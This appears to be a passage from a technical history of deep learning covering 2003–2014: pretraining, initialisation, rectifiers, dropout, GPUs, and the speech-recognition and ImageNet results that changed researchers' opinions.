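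Far fewer accounts exist from the reviewers' side. Reviewers in the 1990s and 2000s were anonymous and had little reason to come forward after 2012 to explain why they had rejected a paper on neural networks. Some of the rejected papers were ahead of their time, but others, judging by Prechelt's count, had not compared their new algorithm with any other.

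## How new training methods and graphics processors removed the obstacles

Between 2003 and 2012, researchers who had stayed with neural networks found remedies for three of the old problems: deep networks trained badly, large ones overfitted, and both took too long to train. Most of the remedies need only a few lines of code, but finding out that they worked usually required faster computers or more data than people had in the 1990s.

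### Training one layer at a time

Deep networks trained badly partly because the error terms shrank as they moved back from the output, which left the lower layers close to their random starting weights. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) avoided this problem by training each layer separately before training the whole network. This first stage became known as pretraining.

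The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the image, and a layer of hidden units, with connections between the two layers that work in both directions. Training it takes no labels:

- Put an image on the visible units, compute the sigmoid of each hidden unit's weighted sum, and switch the unit on with that probability.
- Run the same connections backwards to reconstruct the image from the hidden units, then compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
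- Raise or lower each weight in proportion to how often its two units are on together with the real images, minus how often they are on together with the reconstructions.

If a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for 30% of the real images but only 20% of the reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.1 times the learning rate. The exact rule would require many rounds of reconstruction for each image, so the program stops after a few.

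After training the first layer, the program freezes its weights, converts every image into hidden values, and trains the next layer on those values. Each layer needs information only from the layer directly below it, so the program doesn't have to send errors back through the whole network. A final stage, called fine-tuning, adjusts all the layers together from this much better starting point.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh used hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with about 1.7 million weights in all. Pretraining took a few hours per layer and gave an error rate of 2.49% on the standard 10,000 test digits. Fine-tuning halved that to 1.25%, and the whole process took about a week. They compared the result with other methods that had no built-in knowledge of images:

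| Method | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 125 |
| Support vector machine | 140 |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers | 151 |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer | 153 |
| Nearest neighbour | 280 |

Each of the top results has a standard error of about 11 or 12 misclassified digits, so the lead over the SVM is weak evidence. When the researchers trained their network for six more weeks, its test error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range wider than that lead. The same paper lists the convolutional network of Simard and his colleagues, which made only 40 errors with the help of distorted training images. The 2006 result was important mainly because it showed that a deep, fully connected network could be trained successfully at all.

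Pretraining also partly addressed the worry about having too many weights. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries about 3.3 bits of information, so 60,000 labels carry about 200,000 bits, or one bit for every eight or nine of the network's weights. A 784-pixel image carries far more information than its label. Hinton and his co-authors argued that a network trained to model the images can therefore learn many more weights without overfitting.

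In 2007 Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues in Montreal showed that the restricted Boltzmann machine could be replaced with a layer trained to reproduce its own input, which is simpler to program. They also found that training the layers one by one on the labels, with no unsupervised stage, still worked better than starting from the usual random weights. This led Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, to ask what was wrong with the usual random starting weights.

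### Better starting weights

Xavier Glorot and Bengio trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In their main test, the network had to sort computer-drawn images of one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms and ellipses) into nine combinations. Because the program could draw unlimited new images, overfitting could not explain a bad result.

In one experiment, a sigmoid network with four hidden layers was slow to train because the top hidden layer's values soon fell to nearly 0 and stayed there for a long time before recovering. In a network with five hidden layers, they never recovered.

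In Glorot and Bengio's explanation, the random lower layers scramble the image, so the top hidden units are at first useless for predicting the answer. The output layer quickly comes to rely on its intercepts, and training pushes the unhelpful hidden values towards 0. But a sigmoid is close to 0 only where its curve is almost flat, and the tiny slope there blocks the error terms used to improve the lower layers. The tanh curve, which runs from −1 to 1, avoids this problem because it is steepest where its value is 0.

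The size of the starting weights matters too. Suppose that a layer has n inputs and n′ units, and that the units start on the nearly straight part of their curves. Each weighted sum adds up n products, so its variance is n × Var(w) times the variance of the inputs, where Var(w) is the variance of the starting weights. In the backward sweep, each error term adds up n′ products, so the variance of the errors changes by a factor of n′ × Var(w). Keeping both factors at 1 would require Var(w) to equal 1/n and 1/n′ at once. Glorot and Bengio proposed the compromise

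Var(w) = 2/(n + n′),

which one can get by drawing each weight uniformly between −√(6/(n + n′)) and +√(6/(n + n′)). For two layers of 1,000 units, the limits are ±0.055.

The usual practice was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, or ±0.032 for the same layers. That makes the variance only 1/(3n), so the variance of the error terms falls by a factor of three at every layer. After five layers, the errors are about 16 times smaller. The new start helped a good deal on the shapes, and less on two standard datasets:

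| Curve and starting weights | Shapes: error (%) | Digits: error (%) | Small photographs: error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual start | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 |
| Tanh, usual start | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 |
| Tanh, new start | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 |

A sigmoid network misclassified 83% of the shapes, which is not much better than guessing among nine classes, even though it had as many training images as it could use. The same kind of network had an error rate of 2.2% on digits, so someone who tested only on digits could easily have missed how badly it trained. Glorot and Bengio also trained an SVM and a five-layer tanh network on the same 100,000 shapes. The SVM had an error rate of 59%, and the tanh network had an error rate of 50%.

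LeCun and his co-authors had recommended a similar remedy in 1998, with a curve symmetric about zero and starting weights whose standard deviation is 1/√n. The 2010 formula gives the same standard deviation when layers are of equal size. People had since started using 1/√n as the limit of a uniform distribution instead of its standard deviation, which cut the variance to a third.

The theory also did not fully explain the behavior of these tanh networks. With the usual initial weights, the hidden values shrink on the way up through the layers, just as the error terms shrink on the way down. The derivative for a weight is the product of the two, so at the beginning of training it is about the same size in every layer. The lower layers therefore did not simply receive smaller updates than the upper ones. Glorot and Bengio acknowledged that they could not explain many of their observations.

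### A simpler hidden unit

A rectified linear unit, or rectifier, replaces the S-shaped curve with max(0, v), so it outputs its weighted sum v when v is positive and 0 when v is negative. Its slope is therefore 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. In the chain of five sigmoid units described earlier, with the input and every weight equal to 1, the error term shrank about 460-fold from the top layer to the bottom. With rectifiers, every unit in that chain has a value of 1 and a slope of 1, so the error term does not shrink.

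In a real network, about half of the rectifiers are off for any given input when training starts, and no error passes through a unit that is off. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, worried that this might slow training. They tried a smooth version of the rectifier whose slope never reaches zero, but without pretraining it did worse than the plain rectifier on all four image datasets. They suggested that training works well as long as some units in each layer are on.

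They also trained every network with and without pretraining. These are the error rates for rectifiers:

| Dataset | Training images | With pretraining (%) | Without pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50,000 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 49.96 | 50.86 |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 233,172 | 16.46 | 16.40 |
| Distorted letters and digits | about 82 million | 32.86 | 32.64 |

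Pretraining seemed to help rectifier networks a little on the two smaller datasets and made little difference on the two larger ones. It still helped tanh networks on the toy images, cutting their error from 19.29% to 17.66%. Pretraining was the main technique of the paper that revived interest in deep networks, but within five years it had become optional for anyone with enough labelled data and rectifier units. It remained useful when labels were scarce and unlabelled examples plentiful.

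Rectifiers also trained faster. In their 2012 paper on the ImageNet contest, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton compared two versions of a four-layer convolutional network on small photographs. The version with rectifiers reached a training error of 25% in about a sixth of the passes through the data that the tanh version needed. The comparison measured training speed, not accuracy on new photographs, but faster training let designers try more ideas when a network took days to train.

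### Large networks without overfitting

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed dropout as a remedy for overfitting. Each time the program presents a training case to the network, it leaves out each hidden unit with probability one half. A hidden unit then can't depend on a particular other unit to correct its errors, so it has to learn a feature that is useful in combination with many different sets of units.

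At test time, the program uses all the hidden units but halves their outgoing weights. Suppose two hidden units have the values 2 and 4 and both output weights are 1. Dropout produces four equally likely networks, with outputs of 0, 2, 4 and 6 and an average of 3. The full network with halved weights also gives 3. With more hidden layers the match is only approximate, but Hinton and his co-authors found that halving the weights worked about as well as averaging many dropout networks.

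Dropout averages over 2ᴹ possible networks if there are M hidden units, and saves time because they all share the same weights. Hinton and colleagues described it as an extreme form of bagging. Statisticians should have found this averaging familiar, since Ripley averaged 25 fits of the same network in 1997 and random forests average hundreds of trees.

The best published result on the standard digits for an ordinary network, without pretraining, convolution or distorted images, was 160 errors. Dropping half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110. One of the networks tested had two hidden layers of 2,000 units each and about 5.6 million weights, or more than 90 for every training digit. Under the old rule of ten examples per weight, it would have needed about 56 million training digits, but the dataset had only 60,000.

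Training the networks with dropout took more computing, with 3,000 passes through the training data compared with 30 for the postal-code network of 1989. Dropout also helped less in some other tests. When a network trained on 201,369 newspaper articles had to sort articles into 50 subjects, dropout lowered the error rate from 31.05% to 29.62%.

Adding data is a more direct way to prevent overfitting, and an analyst who knows the subject can sometimes create more. In 2003 Simard and colleagues ranked getting a large training set as the most important practice, ahead of using convolution. They enlarged their set of handwritten digits with elastic distortions, which shift each pixel by a small random amount but shift neighbouring pixels similarly, so the result looks like the same digit written less steadily.

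In published results, a network with a single hidden layer of 800 units and no convolution made 153 errors when trained on the ordinary digits and 70 when trained with distortions. SVMs also improved, from 140 errors to 56, when researchers straightened the digits and added copies shifted by one or two pixels.

### Why graphics processors suit networks

Large networks, thousands of passes and endless distorted images all require a lot of arithmetic. Nearly all of this is matrix products, which a graphics processor (GPU) can compute much faster than an ordinary processor. For example, 100 images of 784 pixels can form a matrix X with one row per image, and the weights into 1,000 hidden units can form a matrix W with one column per unit. The product XW contains all 100,000 weighted sums, each requiring 784 multiplications. None of these sums depends on any other, so a chip with hundreds of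 small arithmetic units can compute many of them at once. The backward sweep is mostly two more matrix products of the same kind.

Computer games had created a large market for graphics processors, because drawing a scene means applying the same calculation to millions of points. Until 2007, researchers who wanted to use these chips to train a neural network had to express the training algorithm as a series of drawing operations, which was awkward. That year the manufacturer Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its chips in a language much like C.

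The reported speed-ups from graphics processors grew quickly. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard of Microsoft expressed a convolutional network's computations as matrix products and trained it on a graphics card three to four times as fast as a basic program did on an ordinary processor. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported speed-ups of up to 70 times for pretraining, and cut the time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

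In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano used a graphics card to test whether deep networks needed pretraining or just more training time. Their networks used no convolution or pretraining, and learned by ordinary backpropagation with one update per image. The program applied new distortions to every training image before each pass, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

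| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46 | 44.2 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35 | 114.5 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44 | 107.7 |

The best network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%), and its second-ranked answer was correct for 30 of those. Convolutional networks held the previous records, with error rates of 0.39% and 0.40%. A difference of four or five digits could easily be due to chance, so the paper's claim of a significant improvement is too strong. Still, a plain network had matched the most elaborate ones, which few people would have expected.

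Cireşan and colleagues measured a 40-fold speed-up for the forward and backward sweeps on a graphics card. Without the card, their best network would have taken more than six months to train. Such ratios depend on how well the program for the ordinary processor is written. The researchers estimated that special instructions could speed up that program by at most a factor of four. If it didn't already use them, adding them could have reduced the graphics card's advantage to about tenfold, but training on the ordinary processor would still have taken nearly seven weeks.

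The largest networks got below a 1% error rate in under two hours of training. About a hundred more hours of training enabled them to classify a few dozen more digits correctly.

Though described as plain, these networks had one advantage. They used the scaled tanh curve that LeCun and his co-authors had recommended in 1998, and random starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05. Glorot and Bengio's formula for starting weights gives a range of ±0.055 for layers of 1,000 units, so the Lugano group had chosen a range close to the theoretical one, whether by luck or by experiment.

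### The 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt one of LeCun's 1989 networks for reading postal codes, which had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 digits. The original took three days to train on a workstation, while Karpathy's copy took 90 seconds on his laptop. The original images seem to have disappeared, so he shrank digits from the later standard collection to the same size. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

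He then added later inventions one after another, keeping the earlier changes each time:

| Change | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Softmax outputs with a matching error measure | 87 |
| A method that adapts the step size for each weight, with a little weight decay | 72 |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and rectifiers | 32 |

With softmax outputs, the network fit all its training digits perfectly, but its test error rose slightly. Overfitting was now the main problem. Randomly shifting the training digits, which reduces overfitting, brought the largest gain, removing 29 test errors. Dropout and rectifiers together removed another 11. Rectifiers alone did little, perhaps because the network had few layers through which error signals could fade. The later changes also needed more passes through the data, so the final version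 would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three.

Karpathy also trained the network on 50,000 digits with no other changes, and it made 54 errors. With both the extra data and the new methods, it made 24. So thirty years of better methods removed more errors than seven times as much data did. But a difference of a few errors between results could be chance, and the gain credited to each change depends on the order in which he made them.

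When Karpathy moved the training to a powerful modern GPU, it ran more slowly than on the laptop, because a network this small, updated after every image, doesn't give the chip enough calculations to run at once. With all the new methods, a researcher in 1989 could have cut the errors by about 60%. Karpathy concluded that further progress would probably require a larger network, which a researcher in 1989 could not have trained.

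### Hardware, data and method

The Lugano group thought that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms, and their figures give this some support. Training their best network took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, at least 34,000 times the 29 billion connection uses in training the 1989 postal-code network. The same training would have taken nearly 300 years on the 1989 workstation.

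Faster hardware alone would not have been enough. Glorot and Bengio trained a five-layer sigmoid network on a modern computer with unlimited images, and it still learned almost nothing about the shapes in them. It needed a different activation function and better starting weights. These changes required no extra computation, so someone could have made them in 1990, but discovering how much they mattered took enough computing power to train deep networks repeatedly.

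Slow computers also held back methods other than neural networks. According to Communications of the ACM, by 1984 IBM had a statistical speech recogniser that could handle 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, programs using the same basic approach could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer.

In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, and not because it is better than other ideas. Neural networks are one of her main examples. For decades, people judged them by their performance on processors that did only a few operations at a time. Graphics processors, which were designed for games, happened to suit them better.

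The "hardware lottery" is a good description of the timing, since nobody built games chips for neural networks. It is less convincing as a full explanation of why networks overtook SVMs, whose kernels also consist largely of matrix products and can run on a GPU. SVMs struggled because the number of kernel values grows with the square of the number of cases. Researchers had also tried to develop suitable hardware themselves, including at Bell Laboratories, which worked on specialised neural-network chips in the 1990s. Still, nobody knows how far some other method would have got with twenty years of equally suitable hardware and equally determined researchers.

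More recent research has estimated these contributions for language models instead of digit readers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware improvements, which provide more operations per dollar, from algorithmic improvements, which provide more performance per operation. It cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates between four and eight times, depending on the reference family of models and the measure of progress, but the margins of error run from one to ten.

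*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate that, over ten years, better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying computing power by more than 10,000, while computing power itself grew by a factor of ten million. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over a third of the combined gain. But the paper also finds that such a division can be misleading, because some improvements save a great deal of computing in huge models but hardly any in small ones.

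An extreme version of this idea appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Let T be the computing power used in training and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual model multiplies the two, so that capability is A × T. In the alternative, it is

T × min(A, T),

which means that better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. If A is 10 and T is 100, capability is 1,000, and doubling A doubles it. If T is only 2, capability is 4, and doubling A changes nothing. In that case, it makes no sense to ask what share of the progress came from algorithms.

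This fits the history of neural networks fairly well, although these studies deal with much larger models. Pretraining a network with 1.7 million weights would have been pointless for someone with 320 digits and a workstation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests the reverse, that researchers may invent methods for large scale because computing power is growing. The same reasoning may help explain the 1990s. People with a slow computer and only a thousand cases looked for methods that got the most out of that data, and the SVM did this very well.

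### Which complaints outlived the old machines

Training had been slow mostly because computers were slow, but when faster hardware arrived, researchers used much of the added speed to train larger networks. The best Lugano network took almost five days to train in 2010, longer than LeCun's networks had taken in 1989. Small networks did become quick to fit, which made it practical to try dozens of settings and random starting weights.

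The belief that extra layers made a network worse was correct for the networks people had trained, which used sigmoid activations and the usual starting weights, but it turned out not to hold for layered models in general.

Overfitting was a problem of the datasets, and the remedy often worked only for images. Distorting images slightly creates more training examples, because a slightly tilted seven is still a seven. But a medical statistician can't add five years to a patient's age and assume that the outcome would have stayed the same, so distortion offered little to people with tabular data. Dropout works with any kind of input, but a neural network trained with it was not guaranteed to beat a random forest on data from a few hundred patients.

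None of the remedies made a fitted network easier to read, and most of them encouraged people to use more weights.

Neural networks also still needed extensive tuning. For their digit networks, the dropout researchers started with a learning rate of 10 and multiplied it by 0.998 after each pass through the training data. They raised the momentum, the fraction of each step carried into the next, from 0.5 to 0.99 over the first 500 passes. They also limited the squared length of the weights into each hidden unit to 15, a value they found by cross-validation. For speech and photographs, they wrote that designing a network required many decisions, which they made by training many designs and keeping the one that did best on held-out data. Graphics processors made that search practical for a laboratory, but it was still far more work than fitting a random forest.

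## How speech and image tests changed opinion, 2009 to 2014

By 2009 a few laboratories could train deep networks, but their best-known results were on handwritten digits, where SVMs did almost as well. Opinion changed when networks began to outperform other methods on problems that people outside those laboratories were already working on, first in speech recognition.

### What the network replaced in a speech recogniser

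A speech recogniser of that time cut a recording into overlapping slices, about a hundred per second, and reduced each slice to a few dozen numbers. A hidden Markov model described each speech sound as a short chain of states, usually three, with a probability for each move from one state to the next. An acoustic model calculated how well each state fitted each slice, and a language model gave the probabilities of different word sequences.

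Engineers usually built the acoustic model from Gaussian mixtures, which describe the slices belonging to a state as a sum of bell curves. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Hinton, Deng and colleagues explain that mixtures are inefficient when the data lie near a curved surface. A few parameters are enough to define a sphere, for example, but covering its surface with bell curves takes a great many. Hinton and his colleagues expected speech to have a similarly simple structure because a speaker produces it by moving relatively few parts of the mouth and throat.

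The new systems replaced only the acoustic model. A network took in a slice and its neighbours and gave the probability of each state given the slice. The hidden Markov model used the probability of the slice given the state, so the program divided each output by how common the state was. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and part of a vowel 0.3. If silence makes up 40% of the training slices and that part of the vowel 1%, the results are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.3/0.01 = 30, so the slice is 20 times as probable given that part of the vowel as given silence.

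Because the rest of the recogniser stayed the same, engineers could attribute most of any change in the error rate to the network. They even used the old system to label the network's training data, matching each slice of a transcribed recording to a state.

Researchers had already tried replacing Gaussian mixtures around 1990, using neural networks with one hidden layer. The benefit was too small to justify switching from the mixtures, which were easier to fit.

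### From 192 sentences to telephone calls

Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton presented the first deep version at a NIPS workshop in 2009. They used TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences on which many groups had already tested their methods. These are some of the results on its 192 core test sentences, including later ones:

| Acoustic model | Speech sounds wrong (%) |
|---|---|
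| Hidden trajectory model, a detailed model of how speech changes over time | 24.8 |
| Six-layer network, random starting weights | 23.4 |
| Six-layer network, pretrained | 22.4 |
| Gaussian mixtures with techniques from large commercial systems | 21.7 |
| Eight-layer network, pretrained, with less processed input | 20.7 |

The sentences contain roughly 7,000 speech sounds, so the standard error is about half a percentage point, and the best network's lead over the best Gaussian mixture is somewhat uncertain. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall that the 2009 result was only slightly better than the hidden trajectory model. But Microsoft researchers found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which was a reason to keep working on networks.

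Engineers had designed the standard speech measurements to suit Gaussian mixtures, which work best when the numbers describing each slice of audio are nearly uncorrelated. Networks didn't need uncorrelated numbers, and giving them less processed measurements reduced their error by 1.7 points.

Success on TIMIT often did not carry over to realistic speech, so the larger tests mattered more. The first used spoken searches from mobile phones, with background noise, music and sloppy pronunciation. A network trained on 24 hours of recordings got 30.4% of sentences wrong, compared with 36.2% for a strong Gaussian system.

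Seide, Li and Yu (2011) of Microsoft then reported a much larger gain in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. Their training data were 309 hours of telephone conversations from a collection called Switchboard. They changed the acoustic model step by step:

| Acoustic model | Parameters (millions) | Word error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 27.4 |
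| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 | 29.4 |
| The same, with five neighbouring slices on each side | 45.1 | 25.7 |
| Seven hidden layers of 2,048 units | 45.1 | 19.6 |
| The same, with improved training labels | 45.1 | 18.6 |
| The same, with two-thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 | 18.5 |

A 1990s-style network with one hidden layer did worse than Gaussian mixtures until it was given the neighbouring slices, and then it did only slightly better. Going from one hidden layer to seven cut the error rate by another 6.1 points without adding any weights. This is unusually clear evidence that depth helped, even though extra layers had long made networks worse. Pretraining contributed less than one point.

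A Gaussian system needed 2,000 hours of recordings, adjustments for each speaker and several passes over the test speech to reach a word error rate of 18.6%. A neural network matched that rate with less than a sixth of the data and a single pass.

In 2012 researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM put their results together in the joint paper by Hinton and colleagues:

| Task | Training data (hours) | Gaussian mixtures: error (%) | Network: error (%) |
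|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0, with more data | 12.3 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |

The network removed a third of the errors on Switchboard but only 7% of those on broadcast news, and it still got nearly half the words in YouTube videos wrong. The researchers were reporting on their own networks, but the rival systems belonged to the same companies, which had tuned them for years and needed them to work. They were therefore stronger competition than critics had found in the cancer studies of the 1990s.

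Networks were slow to run as well as to train, because they use nearly all their weights on every slice of speech. One system took 1.6 seconds to process each second of speech, which is too slow for a live service. Storing the weights less precisely and using special processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds. According to Communications of the ACM, one of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which quickly put it on Android phones.

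Speech engineers changed their minds about neural networks before anyone could fully explain the results. Deng and colleagues admit that the first successful recipe relied on "a lot of intuitive guesses", because training was too slow for them to test each part. Choosing the settings still took considerable skill and experience in 2013.

### Image contests before ImageNet

Neural networks were also winning image contests, though few vision researchers took much notice. Between May 2011 and September 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano won four of them with deep convolutional networks. The tasks were to read Chinese characters, recognise traffic signs, trace nerve cells in microscope images, and find dividing cells in tissue samples.

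Entrants in the traffic-sign contest had to sort photographs of German road signs into 43 types, and many of the photographs were blurred or badly lit. The Lugano networks misread 0.56% of the test signs, compared with 1.16% for human readers on average and 3.86% for a random forest.

A sceptic could still regard these as special cases. Road signs and written characters are flat and designed to be easy to tell apart, and banks had been reading digits with networks since the 1990s. Most objects in ordinary photographs are harder to recognise. A dog, for example, may be lying down, facing away or half hidden behind a chair.

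### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet contains more than 15 million photographs from the web, sorted into about 22,000 categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built it by paying people online to label the images. Some people doubted it was worthwhile. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes a mentor who told Li, "You've taken this idea way too far." Jia Deng, the lead author of the 2009 paper on ImageNet, remembered people asking why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one well.

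The annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 for checking their progress. They then submitted predictions for at least 100,000 more, whose labels the organisers kept secret in 2012. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and the organisers counted the answer as correct if the official label was among them. This rule allowed for photographs that show several things, since each photograph had only one official label. Random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5%.

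Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the network now known as AlexNet and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 650,000 units and 60 million weights in eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected. Its input was a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

The first layer shows how the convolutional part saved weights. It had 96 filters, each looking at a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it needed

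96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights, plus intercepts.

The network applied every filter at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. Without weight sharing, this layer alone would have had about 105 million weights. Almost all of the network's 60 million weights were in the three fully connected layers at the end.

The network had 50 weights for every training photograph, which made it far too large by the old rule of ten examples per weight. Krizhevsky and his co-authors reduced overfitting with dropout and by cutting patches from random positions in each photograph and sometimes mirroring them, which gave 2,048 versions of every image. Training took about 90 passes through the photographs, or five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. They lowered the learning rate by hand three times, when the error on the 50,000 checking photographs stopped falling.

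The usual summary of the contest is 15% against 26%, but the winning figure came from a combination of networks, some with extra training data:

| System | Error, five guesses allowed (%) |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, an average of several classifiers | 26.2 |
| One network | 18.2 |
| Average of five networks | 16.4 |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all 15 million images | 15.3 |

The fairest comparison is probably between the error rates of 16.4% and 26.2%, since both come from averaging the predictions of several models, and the version of the network that scored 16.4% used only the contest's own photographs. The gap of almost ten points is about as large as the more famous one. With so many test images, the standard error of each figure is only about 0.1 points.

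The runner-up used Fisher vectors, which summarise many small patches of an image using hand-designed features. This approach seems to have stopped improving. The best error rate in the contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, but the best entry without a neural network in 2012 was no better.

The network outperformed earlier methods on more than one set of images. On the 2010 contest data, its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published method. On a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, its error rate was 40.9%, compared with 60.9%.

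### What the winners' own tests showed

Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported how much several parts of the system contributed. These figures are for the 2010 data, and the first column allows only one guess per photograph:

| Change to the system | Added error, one guess (points) | Added error, five guesses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not reported |
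| Halve the number of filters in the convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Predict from one view of each photograph instead of ten | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Stop scaling each filter's values by those of its neighbours | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Stop altering colours at random in training | over 1 | not reported |
| Summarise separate regions of the image instead of overlapping ones | 0.4 | 0.3 |

No single item accounts for more than a small part of the lead. Removing a convolutional layer hurt performance even though each one held only a tiny share of the weights, which supports the case for depth. The comparison with a network that had half the filters understates the benefit of a larger network, because the smaller one kept nearly as many weights in its fully connected layers.

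The table lacks its two most interesting rows, which would give the error rates without dropout and without the random patches. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote only that the network overfitted substantially in both cases. Their results therefore don't show how much of the victory came from the amount of data, the size of the network or the methods that controlled overfitting. Testing every part would have taken months, since each training run lasted most of a week.

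A little weight decay lowered the error on the training photographs as well as on new ones. This would have puzzled a statistician, because a penalty on the weights can't improve the best possible fit to the training data. The penalty must have helped the algorithm find a better fit than it would have found otherwise.

### Why this result persuaded people

Many earlier results in favour of neural networks were easy to dismiss because the networks usually beat SVMs and tree ensembles by only a small margin. On ImageNet, the margin was large enough to be clear without a significance test.

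The contest did not favour neural networks. Vision researchers had built the dataset and written the scoring rule, and nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011. Specialists in hand-designed features had already had two years to work with the same photographs. The test labels were secret, so the winners could not have tuned their system to them.

Krizhevsky also published his program for training convolutional networks on graphics cards. A skeptical researcher could buy two cards and repeat much of the work in a week, without learning all the unwritten tricks that had made networks seem like black magic.

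In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark people broadly understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks.

The result also bore on Bienenstock and Geman's 1994 judgement that it was nearly impossible to learn, from realistic training sets, a description of objects that hardly changes with pose or lighting. Krizhevsky and his co-authors looked for such a description in the last hidden layer of their network, which describes each photograph with 4,096 numbers. For several test photographs, they found the training photographs with the most similar numbers. For a photograph of an elephant, these showed other elephants in various poses, even though the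 pixels were generally not similar.

This was only a small selection of examples, and with one guess per photograph, the network was wrong about 37.5% of the time on the 2010 data. But it had learned from only about 1,200 photographs of each category, far fewer than the number of ways even one chair can appear. Bienenstock and Geman had underestimated how much a network could learn about pose and lighting in general from photographs of many different objects.

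### The two years that followed

Not all vision researchers accepted the result at once. At the contest's workshop in October 2012, they debated whether a network that could name the main object in a photograph would also help with other problems. Many of them cared about performance on PASCAL, an older and better-established challenge in which a program also has to locate each object.

About a year later, Ross Girshick and three colleagues at Berkeley answered the question. They took a network trained on ImageNet, adjusted it to the PASCAL images, and used it to describe regions that might contain an object. In the last step, a set of SVMs decided what each region contained. The system's score was more than 30% higher than the previous best.

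One entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest used a deep network. Almost every entrant used neural networks in 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum, and nearly all the entries did in 2014. The error rate fell by a further factor of three by 2015, and the organisers ended the contest in 2017.

In a prologue and epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues praised vision researchers for switching to neural networks within "the next year or two". They wrote that most of these researchers had assumed nobody would ever solve the problem just by training a network on labelled photographs. This is the winners' account of their opponents' views, but it agrees with the reasons reviewers gave for rejecting LeCun's paper earlier in 2012.

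The change went beyond computer vision. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) estimated how often researchers published on different machine-learning methods between 1993 and 2018, and found that work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013. Bengio's students had once worried that reviewers would reject any paper on neural networks, but in 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, which *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes as a venue dedicated to deep learning.

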